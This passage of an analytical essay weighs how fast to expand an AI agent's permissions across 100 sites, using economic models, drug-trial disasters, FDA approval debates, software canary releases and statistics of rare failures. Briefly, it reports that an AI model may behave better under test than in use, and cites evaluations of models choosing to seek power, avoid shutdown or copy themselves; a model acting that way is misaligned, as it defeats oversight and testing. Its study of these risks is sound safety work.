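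A quota limits how far a technology can expand but not how fast. Speed matters if people learn both by using the technology and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives the example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time. Learning through use risks expanding something dangerous that nobody can reverse, while waiting delays the benefits.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a developer can expand deployment in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out, from its own information alone, how fast it would expand deployment if it controlled the technology itself. It then updates the cap as evidence arrives. A speed limit based on Gans's irreversible example would allow deployment at 59% of sites in the first year, and at the rest in the second if no harm had appeared. Without the limit, a company that bore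 only half of the damage would deploy everywhere in the first year.

The speed limit gives the best worst-case result whatever extra information the developer has. This holds for a wide range of developers that care less about losses, relative to gains, than society does. If the developer knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than controlling the expansion directly, so no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control gives in that case.

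A developer that knows more than the regulator may choose to expand more slowly than the limit allows. It gives up some immediate gains for the option to stay small if bad news arrives. Relative to its gains, society suffers more from harm than the developer does, so slowing down must be worth at least as much to society once the two payoffs are on the same scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for the final period and then work backwards to the first. The developer therefore either expands as fast as the regulator would or slows down in a way that helps society.

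Other policies can give the same guarantee at first, but the regulator would later have a reason to change them. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the speed limit is the only one of these policies that the regulator would always want to keep.

Both policies limit the total scale of a technology and leave the developer free below the limit. This supports the barbell's hard cap and the real freedom under it. It doesn't support concentrating that freedom at a few sites, because a uniformly cautious deployment can stay under the same cap.

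A limit on speed is useful only if something improves while people wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) examines a stricter promise, which caps the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and also limits how late each new level of capability may arrive. A regulator can guarantee both only if it knows that safety research is at least moderately productive.

Without any safety research, the final AI system in Gan's scenario would exceed the risk cap by a factor of about 57, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 months. The deadline is 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, researchers cannot meet both the cap and the deadline. These figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a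 forecasting group, not on measurements.

Gan also distinguishes the danger of introducing a more capable system from the danger of continuing to operate the current one. Going slower does not by itself reduce the first danger, and it increases the second, since people spend longer with each system. The company's 95 locked sites have the same problem on a smaller scale, because each extra month of the trial gives staff more chances to approve a bad payment.

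### Trials too small to change a decision

A small trial can cost more than its information is worth. In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed more generally that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has almost no value, while its cost may be substantial.

This is because a little information changes the company's decision only slightly, and a slight change to what was already the best available decision makes little difference. Suppose the company wants to match the agent's permission to an unknown ideal level, and its loss grows with the square of its error. If a trial's result has a correlation of 0.1 with the ideal level, the company can use it to remove 1% of its expected loss. Raising the correlation fivefold, to 0.5, raises that reduction 25-fold, to 25%.

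When the choice is between deploying and not deploying, weak information can be worth nothing. If the chance of a flaw in Gans's reversible case rises to 40%, the company expects to lose $200,000 a year from full deployment, so it should keep the agent locked unless it becomes more confident. Deploying is profitable on average only if the chance of a flaw is below one-third. A quiet year lowers it that far only if the trial covered more than a quarter of the sites.

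| Sites in the first year | Expected first-year loss | Value of what the company learns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| 25 | $50,000 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| 50 | $100,000 | $180,000 | +$80,000 |
| 100 | $200,000 | $540,000 | +$340,000 |

A ten-site trial would not change the decision the company had already made, because harm would confirm it and a year without harm would not be reassuring enough to overturn it. The company does better with no trial than with any trial of fewer than about 35 sites.

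A small trial is worth more if the company would otherwise deploy. At a 30% chance of a flaw, the company expects a profit and would deploy, but harm at even one site would change its decision. Each trial site, including the first, adds about $5,400 to the expected value of the information. The Radner–Stiglitz result doesn't apply here because the trial has a small chance of producing conclusive evidence of a flaw, rather than being certain to produce weak evidence.

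This is a problem for the barbell, because its trial must be able to justify expanding to the other sites. If the company wouldn't expand even after a trial with no incidents, the trial can still earn money or teach staff how to use the agent, but its safety results won't affect the decision.

### Assumptions that favour a small trial

Five sites can be enough if a flaw is easier to find than Gans assumes. Gans notes that another economic model, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), includes beta testing that can produce a signal without adoption. In such a model, the best test is as small as possible.

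A more moderate assumption is that each site with full permission independently has a 60% chance of revealing the flaw within a year. Five such sites then have a 99% chance of revealing it. The table shows the best number of sites for the first year under this assumption and three others, with the same benefits and damage as before.

| How the company learns about a flaw | 30% chance of a flaw, reversible | 30%, irreversible | 40%, reversible | 40%, irreversible |
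|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The chance of discovery equals the share of sites in use | 100 | 59 | 100 | 0 |
| A laboratory finds half of all flaws | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each site has a 60% chance of revealing it | 100 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The company should run a small trial only in the case shown in the last row. A few sites would reveal almost everything that 100 would, so the company gains little by exposing more. It also needs a reason to delay deployment at the other sites, which is either that it can't reverse a mistake or that it expects to lose money by deploying without better information. If deployment is reversible and profitable on average, the company should deploy everywhere, even though five sites would reveal the flaw.

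The trial's value depends heavily on how likely each site is to reveal the flaw. If each site had only a 5% chance, five sites would together have a 23% chance of revealing it. If the company initially put the chance of a flaw at 40%, it would still consider the risk slightly too high to deploy after a year with no sign of the flaw at those sites, so the trial would not help it decide.

These calculations support a small amount of deployment, but not necessarily a barbell. Uniform caution that gives each of 100 sites a permission of 0.05 uses the same total amount of deployment as the barbell. If a site's chance of revealing the flaw is proportional to its permission, each of these sites has a 3% chance, and together they have a 95% chance, close to the barbell's 99%. If the chance instead depends on the square of the permission, the 100 sites together have only a 14% chance. The barbell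 is therefore much better for learning only when flaws appear mainly at high permission.

These calculations also assume that the damage from a trial is proportional to its size, which is false if one free site could cause a catastrophe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a system that has to learn even though some errors are irreparable, and that can choose not to act. The system starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and behaves unpredictably in others. The paper's algorithm experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which roughly means in situations that are not too unfamiliar.

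The company could use the same rule to choose its free sites, but it would learn little about how the agent behaves in very unfamiliar situations. To test the agent in those situations, the company would need another way to limit the damage, such as a copy of its systems with no connection to real accounts.

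## Staged trials and approval of new drugs

Drug developers cannot avoid unfamiliar situations, because someone has to be the first to take a new compound. Tests on animals and human cells let developers look for harm without exposing people to the drug, but the results can mislead. Developers therefore also limit how many people take the drug and how much each person takes.

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and before then hardly anyone outside a trial can get it. Manski points out that the share of patients taking a drug therefore stays close to zero until approval and may approach 100% afterwards. During the trials, exposure resembles a barbell, because a few people take the drug and almost everyone else takes none. But trials start with very small doses and then raise them, whereas the five free sites start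 with full permission.

### From the first dose to the market

Companies test a drug in three phases before they apply for approval. Manski gives these typical figures for the United States.

| Phase | Participants | Number | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy volunteers | 20–80 | 1 year | Learn how the drug acts and which doses are safe |
| 2 | Patients with the disease | Several hundred | 2 years | Get early evidence of benefits and short-term side effects |
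| 3 | Patients with the disease | Several hundred to several thousand | 3 years | Get further evidence of both |

After approval, the FDA often requires more studies, known as phase 4, and collects reports of harm. Companies can be slow to do the studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

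Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a company can set the first human dose by taking the highest dose that did not harm animals, converting it to an equivalent human exposure, and reducing it by a safety factor. The factor should be larger if the drug is novel, its effects are hard to reverse, or the animal results may not predict its effects in people. The company should also estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people. If it knows little about how the drug will act, it can base the first dose on that estimate instead.

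Before the trial starts, the company sets a maximum exposure and the largest permitted dose increase from one group of volunteers to the next. Within each group, one volunteer normally takes the drug first, sometimes alongside another who takes a placebo. The researchers wait and review the results before treating the others. They also review each group's results before moving to a higher dose.

In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but less dangerous ones. The agency also wants companies to consider putting outside experts on the committee that reviews the results. In later trials, a data safety monitoring board examines interim results and decides whether the trial should continue.

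It takes much less evidence to stop a trial than to approve a drug. One reaction that the drug might have caused is enough to halt dosing, while the FDA normally wants two independent trials showing a benefit. A company with five free sites could adopt the same imbalance. It could lock all five after one serious incident that the agent may have caused, since every site runs the same model.

### Two trials that went wrong

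On March 13, 2006, doctors at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody called TGN1412, only minutes apart. The drug made their immune cells release large amounts of signalling proteins. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* records that all six had multiple organ failure. They survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design.

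*Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose human doses, points out that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys. The safety margin failed because the drug's target is distributed differently on human and monkey immune cells. A similar problem had contributed to five deaths in a 1993 trial of the antiviral drug fialuridine, which damaged human cells in a way the animal studies had not revealed.

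The British regulator blamed the drug, not the trial's design. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, disagreed in the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, arguing that dosing the men one at a time could have led to fewer serious reactions. The drug caused the injuries, but the men fell ill so quickly that waiting a day after the first dose would probably have spared the other five. An expert group led by Gordon Duff later recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and waiting before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

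The second trial, in Rennes, France, tested BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat et al., 2016) reports that 84 healthy volunteers had already taken the drug in successive groups with no severe reactions. Some had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and others up to 20 mg a day for ten days.

In January 2016, the researchers gave six more volunteers 50 mg a day and two a placebo. One of the six died. Kerbrat and colleagues had permission to describe four of the six, three of whom developed a rapidly worsening brain disorder starting on the fifth day, as HealthDay (2016) reports. By then, each had taken at most 250 mg. Earlier volunteers had taken 200 mg over ten days without severe harm, so the three had taken at most 50 mg more, but at least twice as fast.

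The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), commissioned by the French medicines regulator ANSM, found that animal data had been a poor guide here too. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's natural cannabis-like substances. The animal results implied that completely blocking the enzyme in people would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was almost enough. Blocking also increased unusually steeply with the dose. At 50 mg, the drug could add almost nothing to its intended effect but could still act on other enzymes, which the committee considered a possible cause of the harm.

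David Jones of the British regulator told a 2018 meeting of the Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry that the London trial had led to the first European guideline, in 2007, and the Rennes trial to its revision ten years later. The revision extended the practice of dosing one volunteer before the others to trials of repeated doses. It also advises companies setting the maximum exposure to consider the point at which a drug has fully blocked its target. Dosing one volunteer first would have protected the others in Rennes only if the researchers had waited at least five days before dosing them.

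Such disasters are rare. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* finds that serious reactions are seldom reported in trials of this kind, outside cancer treatment. In both disasters, the trial's small size limited the number of people exposed to the dangerous dose to six, but it didn't limit the harm to each of them, which could be permanent injury or death. Having only five free sites would likewise not limit the harm at each one.

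### What trials miss

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. They can easily miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

A JAMA study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 32% of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a significant safety event (Brennan, 2017). The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and 59 safety announcements. The typical first event came 4.2 years after approval (Medical Xpress, 2017).

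Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the approval process seems to have been much better at deciding whether a drug was safe enough to sell than at finding all its dangers. But these figures don't include harm that nobody has noticed.

More recent figures look worse, partly because they count more kinds of event. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that reached the market through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. They found later safety actions for 36 of the drugs (69%), with the first typically coming after 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing's team did not count. Six drugs had new boxed warnings, four had safety announcements and two left the market for safety reasons, so at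 most 12 of the 52 (23%) had an event of the kind Downing's team counted. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025) found new boxed warnings for 14 of 37 targeted cancer drugs (38%).

Finding these harms also depends on looking for them. In Mooghali and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses when it already suspected a problem, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, a company that stopped monitoring its AI agent after a successful trial would probably miss some faults.

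Trials also reveal little about intermediate doses. *Novel Approaches to Optimization of Drug Dosages* (Manski, 2025) attributes this partly to incentives in cancer research. A high dose is more likely to pass the FDA's test of effectiveness and can earn the manufacturer more money. Doctors initially gave the breast cancer drug trastuzumab for 12 months, but a later trial found that six months worked about as well and caused fewer heart problems. A company that tested its AI agent only with no permissions and with full permissions could likewise miss an intermediate level that was better than either.

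### Drug lag and accelerated approval

Keeping a drug off the market during trials harms patients if the drug works. Economists call the delay drug lag. A 1962 law required companies to prove their drugs were effective. In the classic estimate of the harm, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

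The effect of such a law is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, note that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades, a decline that industry experts attribute partly to rising trial costs and a shortage of easy targets.

Accelerated approval gives a more direct idea of what patients lose by waiting. The FDA created this route during the AIDS crisis for serious diseases with few treatments. A company can sell a drug on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better lives, but it then has to confirm the benefit in another trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through this route had gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life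 by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average.

About half of the accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. In 2022, federal inspectors found that companies had missed the original deadlines for 35 of the 104 drugs still awaiting confirmation. The evidence for full approval can also be weak. Some cancer drugs gained accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. Of those that later won full approval, a third did not improve survival or quality of life.

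Patients who take a drug outside a trial have no safety board monitoring them. Selling a drug early also makes it harder to find out whether it works, because fewer people volunteer for a trial once they can get the drug from a doctor. Similarly, a company that released its agent to all 100 offices would have no locked sites left for comparison.

Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report progress about every 180 days. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA can withdraw approval faster if a company doesn't conduct the trial diligently. By 2025, FDA guidance had defined when a trial counts as under way, and it requires labels to explain what remains uncertain about a drug's benefits.

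The FDA has also become more willing to withdraw drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of approved cancer uses from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since then. But withdrawing an approval is still slow when the company objects. Removing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30 months, and removing the cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months under the new law.

Withdrawing a treatment also doesn't help patients it has already harmed. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, received accelerated approval in 2023. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA granted full approval for patients who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. Several patients then died of liver failure. The FDA demanded that the manufacturer stop shipments, but after protests from families it allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

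### Manski's proposal for partial approval

Manski thinks the FDA should partially approve new drugs while trials continue, rather than move suddenly from almost no use to unlimited use. Phase 3 trials would run long enough to measure the outcomes patients care about, such as survival. Meanwhile, the company would have a renewable licence to sell a limited amount of the drug. At each renewal, perhaps once a year, the FDA would use his minimax-regret formula to reset the limit. When the trial ended, the FDA would either lift the limit or ban further sales.

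The proposal addresses the risk that a misleading surrogate endpoint will lead the FDA to approve a drug that is worse than the existing treatment or reject one that is better. Only a longer trial, not a larger one, would reveal these errors, and drug companies and patients tend to resist longer trials because they delay access. Limited sales in the meantime would make the wait easier to accept.

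Manski concedes several practical problems. Outside the trial, the company would sell its quota, presumably at the most profitable price, so patients would not have an equal chance of getting the drug. Those who did get it might differ from other patients, which would make their results harder to interpret. If the evidence never showed which treatment was better, the formula would make the limit permanent, and Manski doubts that companies and patients would accept that.

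The sales could also expose many more people to the drug than a trial does. If 100,000 people a year had the deadly disease in Manski's example, the formula's starting share of 30% would give the drug to 30,000 patients, compared with at most several thousand in a typical phase 3 trial. The earlier phases would reduce the uncertainty before any sales began, but harms as slow to appear as those in Downing's study could still affect many people.

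### An FDA for AI

Some researchers and campaigners want a similar system for the most capable AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market, or sometimes even develop, a product until a regulator approves it based on safety experiments. The paper cites the FDA and the US aviation regulator as successful examples.

The main attraction of requiring approval is the incentive it creates. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak argue that drug companies have strong reasons to obey the law because they cannot sell anything without approval. Large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company also needs future approvals, which gives it a reason to keep the regulator's trust even when its current products are profitable.

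They doubt that the conditions for such a system exist for AI yet. Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for and can measure them. Liver damage, for example, has standard tests and decades of data behind it. AI has no comparable list of harms, and testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than in use, while a drug's chemistry is the same in both.

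A regulator would also have trouble controlling unapproved models. A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but someone could steal an AI model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these problems permanent. The United States began inspecting drugs and removing dangerous ones in 1906, decades before it required approval for most of them, and learned from the experience. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from mistakes is a poor plan if one could be catastrophic. *Certified Safe* also calls for preparatory steps before regulators apply the scheme to the most capable models.

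The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the US government may already have created an FDA for AI in practice. In the summer of 2026, officials evaluated leading models and kept some off the market, without explaining what made those models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Drug companies know roughly which trials they have to run, but an AI company can't design a trial to meet a standard it doesn't know.

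### One body, a dose and a fixed product

Drug trials depend on three features that AI systems only partly share. The first is that a drug usually acts on one body at a time. TGN1412 injured everyone who received it, but it couldn't spread to other patients in the hospital. Some treatments, such as live vaccines, can spread, but specialists know many of the warning signs. An AI agent is almost as well contained only if its site has separate accounts, records and software. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from the safety record of drug trials about the chance that its own containment will fail.

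An agent's spending limit, tools and number of customers are somewhat like a drug's dose, and the company could start each one small and increase it in fixed steps. It could also give the agent more freedom at one site before the other four. But the Rennes trial shows that a safe record at one level can be a poor predictor of safety at the next. The volunteers there became ill only after several days, so the company would also have to wait long enough for slow faults to appear at the first site.

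Finally, a drug stays the same product after approval, which is the feature AI systems most clearly lack. Carpenter and Ezell note that developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new software, and either change may alter its risks. The company could keep one version of its agent fixed, if the supplier allowed it, and test every new version as though it were a new drug. But the three phases of drug trials before approval take about six years, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model many times. Even a three-month trial for each version would leave the company running older models for longer, including any with faults the supplier had already fixed.

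## Canary releases in software and what a small trial can detect

Software companies also have to test products that keep changing. Some release new versions many times a day, so a trial lasting months would be useless to them. Many companies instead use a canary release, which puts a new version on a small share of machines or gives it to a small share of users before the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground as a warning, since bad air affected the birds first.

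At any moment, a canary release resembles a barbell, because a few users get the whole change and everyone else gets none. But it usually ends within hours or days, and if engineers see no problem, they give everyone the new version. The company with 100 sites might keep 95 of them locked for much longer.

### How a canary release works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Workbook, describes how engineers first send a small share of real traffic to the new version. This share is the canary, and the traffic that still goes to the old version is the control. The engineers compare the two on measures that users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. They return the canary's users to the old version if it does clearly worse, and widen the release if it does about as well.

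Suppose a new version fails 20% of requests. If it went to everyone, a fifth of all requests would fail until engineers fixed it. If it gets only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. But a 1% rate could easily be mistaken for ordinary noise, so engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately. The company with 100 sites would likewise need to track errors at the five free offices separately from the company total.

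The control has to run at the same time as the canary. An engineer who replaces the whole system on Monday and compares its performance with the weekend's can't tell a fault from a change in how people use the service. The two groups should also share as little as possible. If a fault in the canary slows down a database that both groups use, both get worse and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends also checking the system against fixed targets.

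A larger or longer canary gives a clearer result, but it exposes more users or delays the release. Google suggests starting with a very small canary and looking for obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes, then widening it and adding measures that need more data. The canary also has to last at least as long as one task, which could be several weeks for an agent that handles insurance claims.

Engineers can test a new version without exposing users to it by copying live traffic to it and discarding its responses. The company can already run a similar test at its 95 locked sites by comparing the payments the agent proposes with the staff's decisions. This would reveal many errors at little extra risk, but not how customers or other firms respond when the agent acts alone.

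*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that automates much of this process. In the paper's example, each stage lasts a day.

| Day | Users with the new feature | Control group | Users outside the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
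| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the new feature makes an important measure significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can withdraw the feature. Otherwise, the system either widens the release or holds it at the current stage. Zhao and colleagues compared a fixed timetable with two rules that adapt to the results. One is designed to include enough users to detect a change of a chosen size. The other widens the release as fast as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding a set loss near 10%.

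They tested the rules on a week of real data from a harmless feature, and on versions of that data with an added fault that changed one measure by about 5%. Every rule caught the fault in at least 97% of runs.

| Rule for widening the release | Average time to detect the fault | Average time to release a sound feature fully | Faulty runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 hours | 67 hours | 12% |
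| Timetable of 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 hours | 63 hours | 22% |
| Enough users to detect a 5% change | 54 hours | 60 hours | 14% |
| Chance of excess loss near 10% | 44 hours | 52 hours | 12% |

The faster timetable saved only about four hours on a sound feature but nearly doubled the share of faulty runs with excessive losses. The system needed an average of 9,000 to 11,200 observations to detect the fault, depending on the rule. Zhao and colleagues caution that a feature with no alerts may still have a flaw that the sample was too small to reveal. A feature that passed a test in a couple of cities may fail in others.

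According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users.

Canary releases also delay improvements. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, studied prediction models that operators have to retrain as conditions change. Each retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary before it replaced the old one. When they weighted retraining no more heavily than one wrong prediction, removing the canary gave better overall results on 11 of 13 data streams. But they gave every wrong prediction the same weight, so their test leaves out the rare, very large losses that give a company the best reason to use a canary.

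### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Engineers want to stop a bad release immediately, so they tend to check the results repeatedly. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. At the 5% level, that check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further check adds another chance of one. If 14 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Checks on a growing set of data overlap, so the chance still rises with each check, but more slowly.

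*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a sequential test developed for Netflix to limit the false alarms caused by checking results repeatedly. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, checking after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while the sequential test raised none.

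The sequential test allows for all future checks from the start. For each version, it estimates the share of observations below every possible value, such as the share of videos that start within one second. It then draws a band around those estimates. For an ordinary test with n observations and an accepted error rate of α, the band can extend on each side by

√[ln(2/α) / (2n)].

The true shares then lie inside the band with a probability of at least 1 − α, but only if engineers check once. Netflix's test uses a wider margin,

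0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n},

where e is about 2.718. With this margin, the true shares stay inside the band at every check with a probability of at least 1 − α. To compare two versions, the test divides the accepted error rate between them and raises an alarm as soon as their bands separate anywhere.

With 1,000 observations of one version and an α of 5%, the ordinary margin is 4.3 percentage points, and the sequential margin, which allows engineers to check the results at any time, is 8.7. The sequential band is therefore about twice as wide, and engineers need about four times as many observations to reduce its margin to 4.3 points.

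Netflix receives enough observations to make this practical. In one canary, the new version slowed the start of videos, and the test detected the problem after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on multiple devices, and the test detected it after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. Two examples can't show how often the test succeeds, but they show that a canary can catch a common fault before it affects many people.

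The test also compares whole distributions, so it can find faults that an average would hide. A new version might start most videos slightly sooner and a few much later, leaving the average delay unchanged. Lindon and colleagues argue that an extra delay does more harm to viewers who already wait a long time, because they are more likely to cancel. Harm is therefore convex in the delay, and by Jensen's inequality, more varied delays do more harm even if the average delay stays the same.

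Engineers can decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and end the canary once the bands rule out anything larger. The company could use this method for frequent errors such as misread invoices. After something as serious as an unauthorised transfer, it should lock the free sites without waiting for statistical significance.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfect statistical test can find only failures that happen during the canary. If each use has a chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

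p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1 million |
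| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million | 1,000 |

The same arithmetic explains why drug trials with a few thousand patients miss rare side effects. The problem is worse for software, which can go from 10,000 uses to a billion within days.

Suppose an agent with full permission handles 100 tasks a day at each office. In 90 days, it completes 45,000 tasks at the five offices where it has full permission. If none of those tasks goes seriously wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one serious failure in 15,000 tasks. With full permission at all 100 offices, the agent would handle 10,000 tasks a day, so a failure rate at that bound would mean about two serious failures every three days.

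If a permission level of 0.05 lets the agent handle one task in 20 at every office, it also handles 45,000 tasks in 90 days under uniform moderate caution, which gives the same 3/n bound. But the bound applies only to later tasks that resemble those in the trial. Uniform caution covers all 100 offices, but the agent may handle only routine tasks there, which would give no evidence about harder ones. Under the barbell, the agent handles every kind of task, but at only five offices, whose customers may be unusual.

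The rule also assumes that the company notices every failure. If staff detect only half of them, the true bound is twice as high.

A clean trial is therefore a poor reason to remove the cap on losses. If the company drops the prepaid accounts when it expands to all 100 sites, it loses their protection just as rare failures become likely.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that has produced only harmless answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring this chance for each question and studying how the highest chances grow as they add more questions.

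As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. A tenfold increase in questions has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by the same proportion. The riskiest question in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1.7%.

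The full method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

They tested it mainly on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

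These results are useful for deciding what to investigate, but with a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true risk of 1%. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quicker to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts.

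Jones and colleagues also used the method to forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Its forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They point out that a model's answers may not match how it behaves when it can act.

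The method assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions and that users don't adapt to the model's behaviour. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas going from 1,000 questions to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. Someone also has to define the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast a failure mode that nobody has imagined. Engineers running a canary release, by contrast, don't have to predict a fault to detect it, as long as it affects something they measure.

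A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), confirms that the method can badly underestimate risk when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. For all eleven models tested on real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. The paper proposes training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In two small experiments, this reduced the squared error of forecasts on new data by factors of 14 to 60.

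*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the risk from a single question with fewer samples. Researchers create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often, and correct for the difference. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. If harmful answers were that rare, 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including one.

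Simulating normal use has the same limitation as a canary. OpenAI estimates how common different behaviours will be by running models on prompts like those they would receive after release, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

### Updates that went to everyone at once

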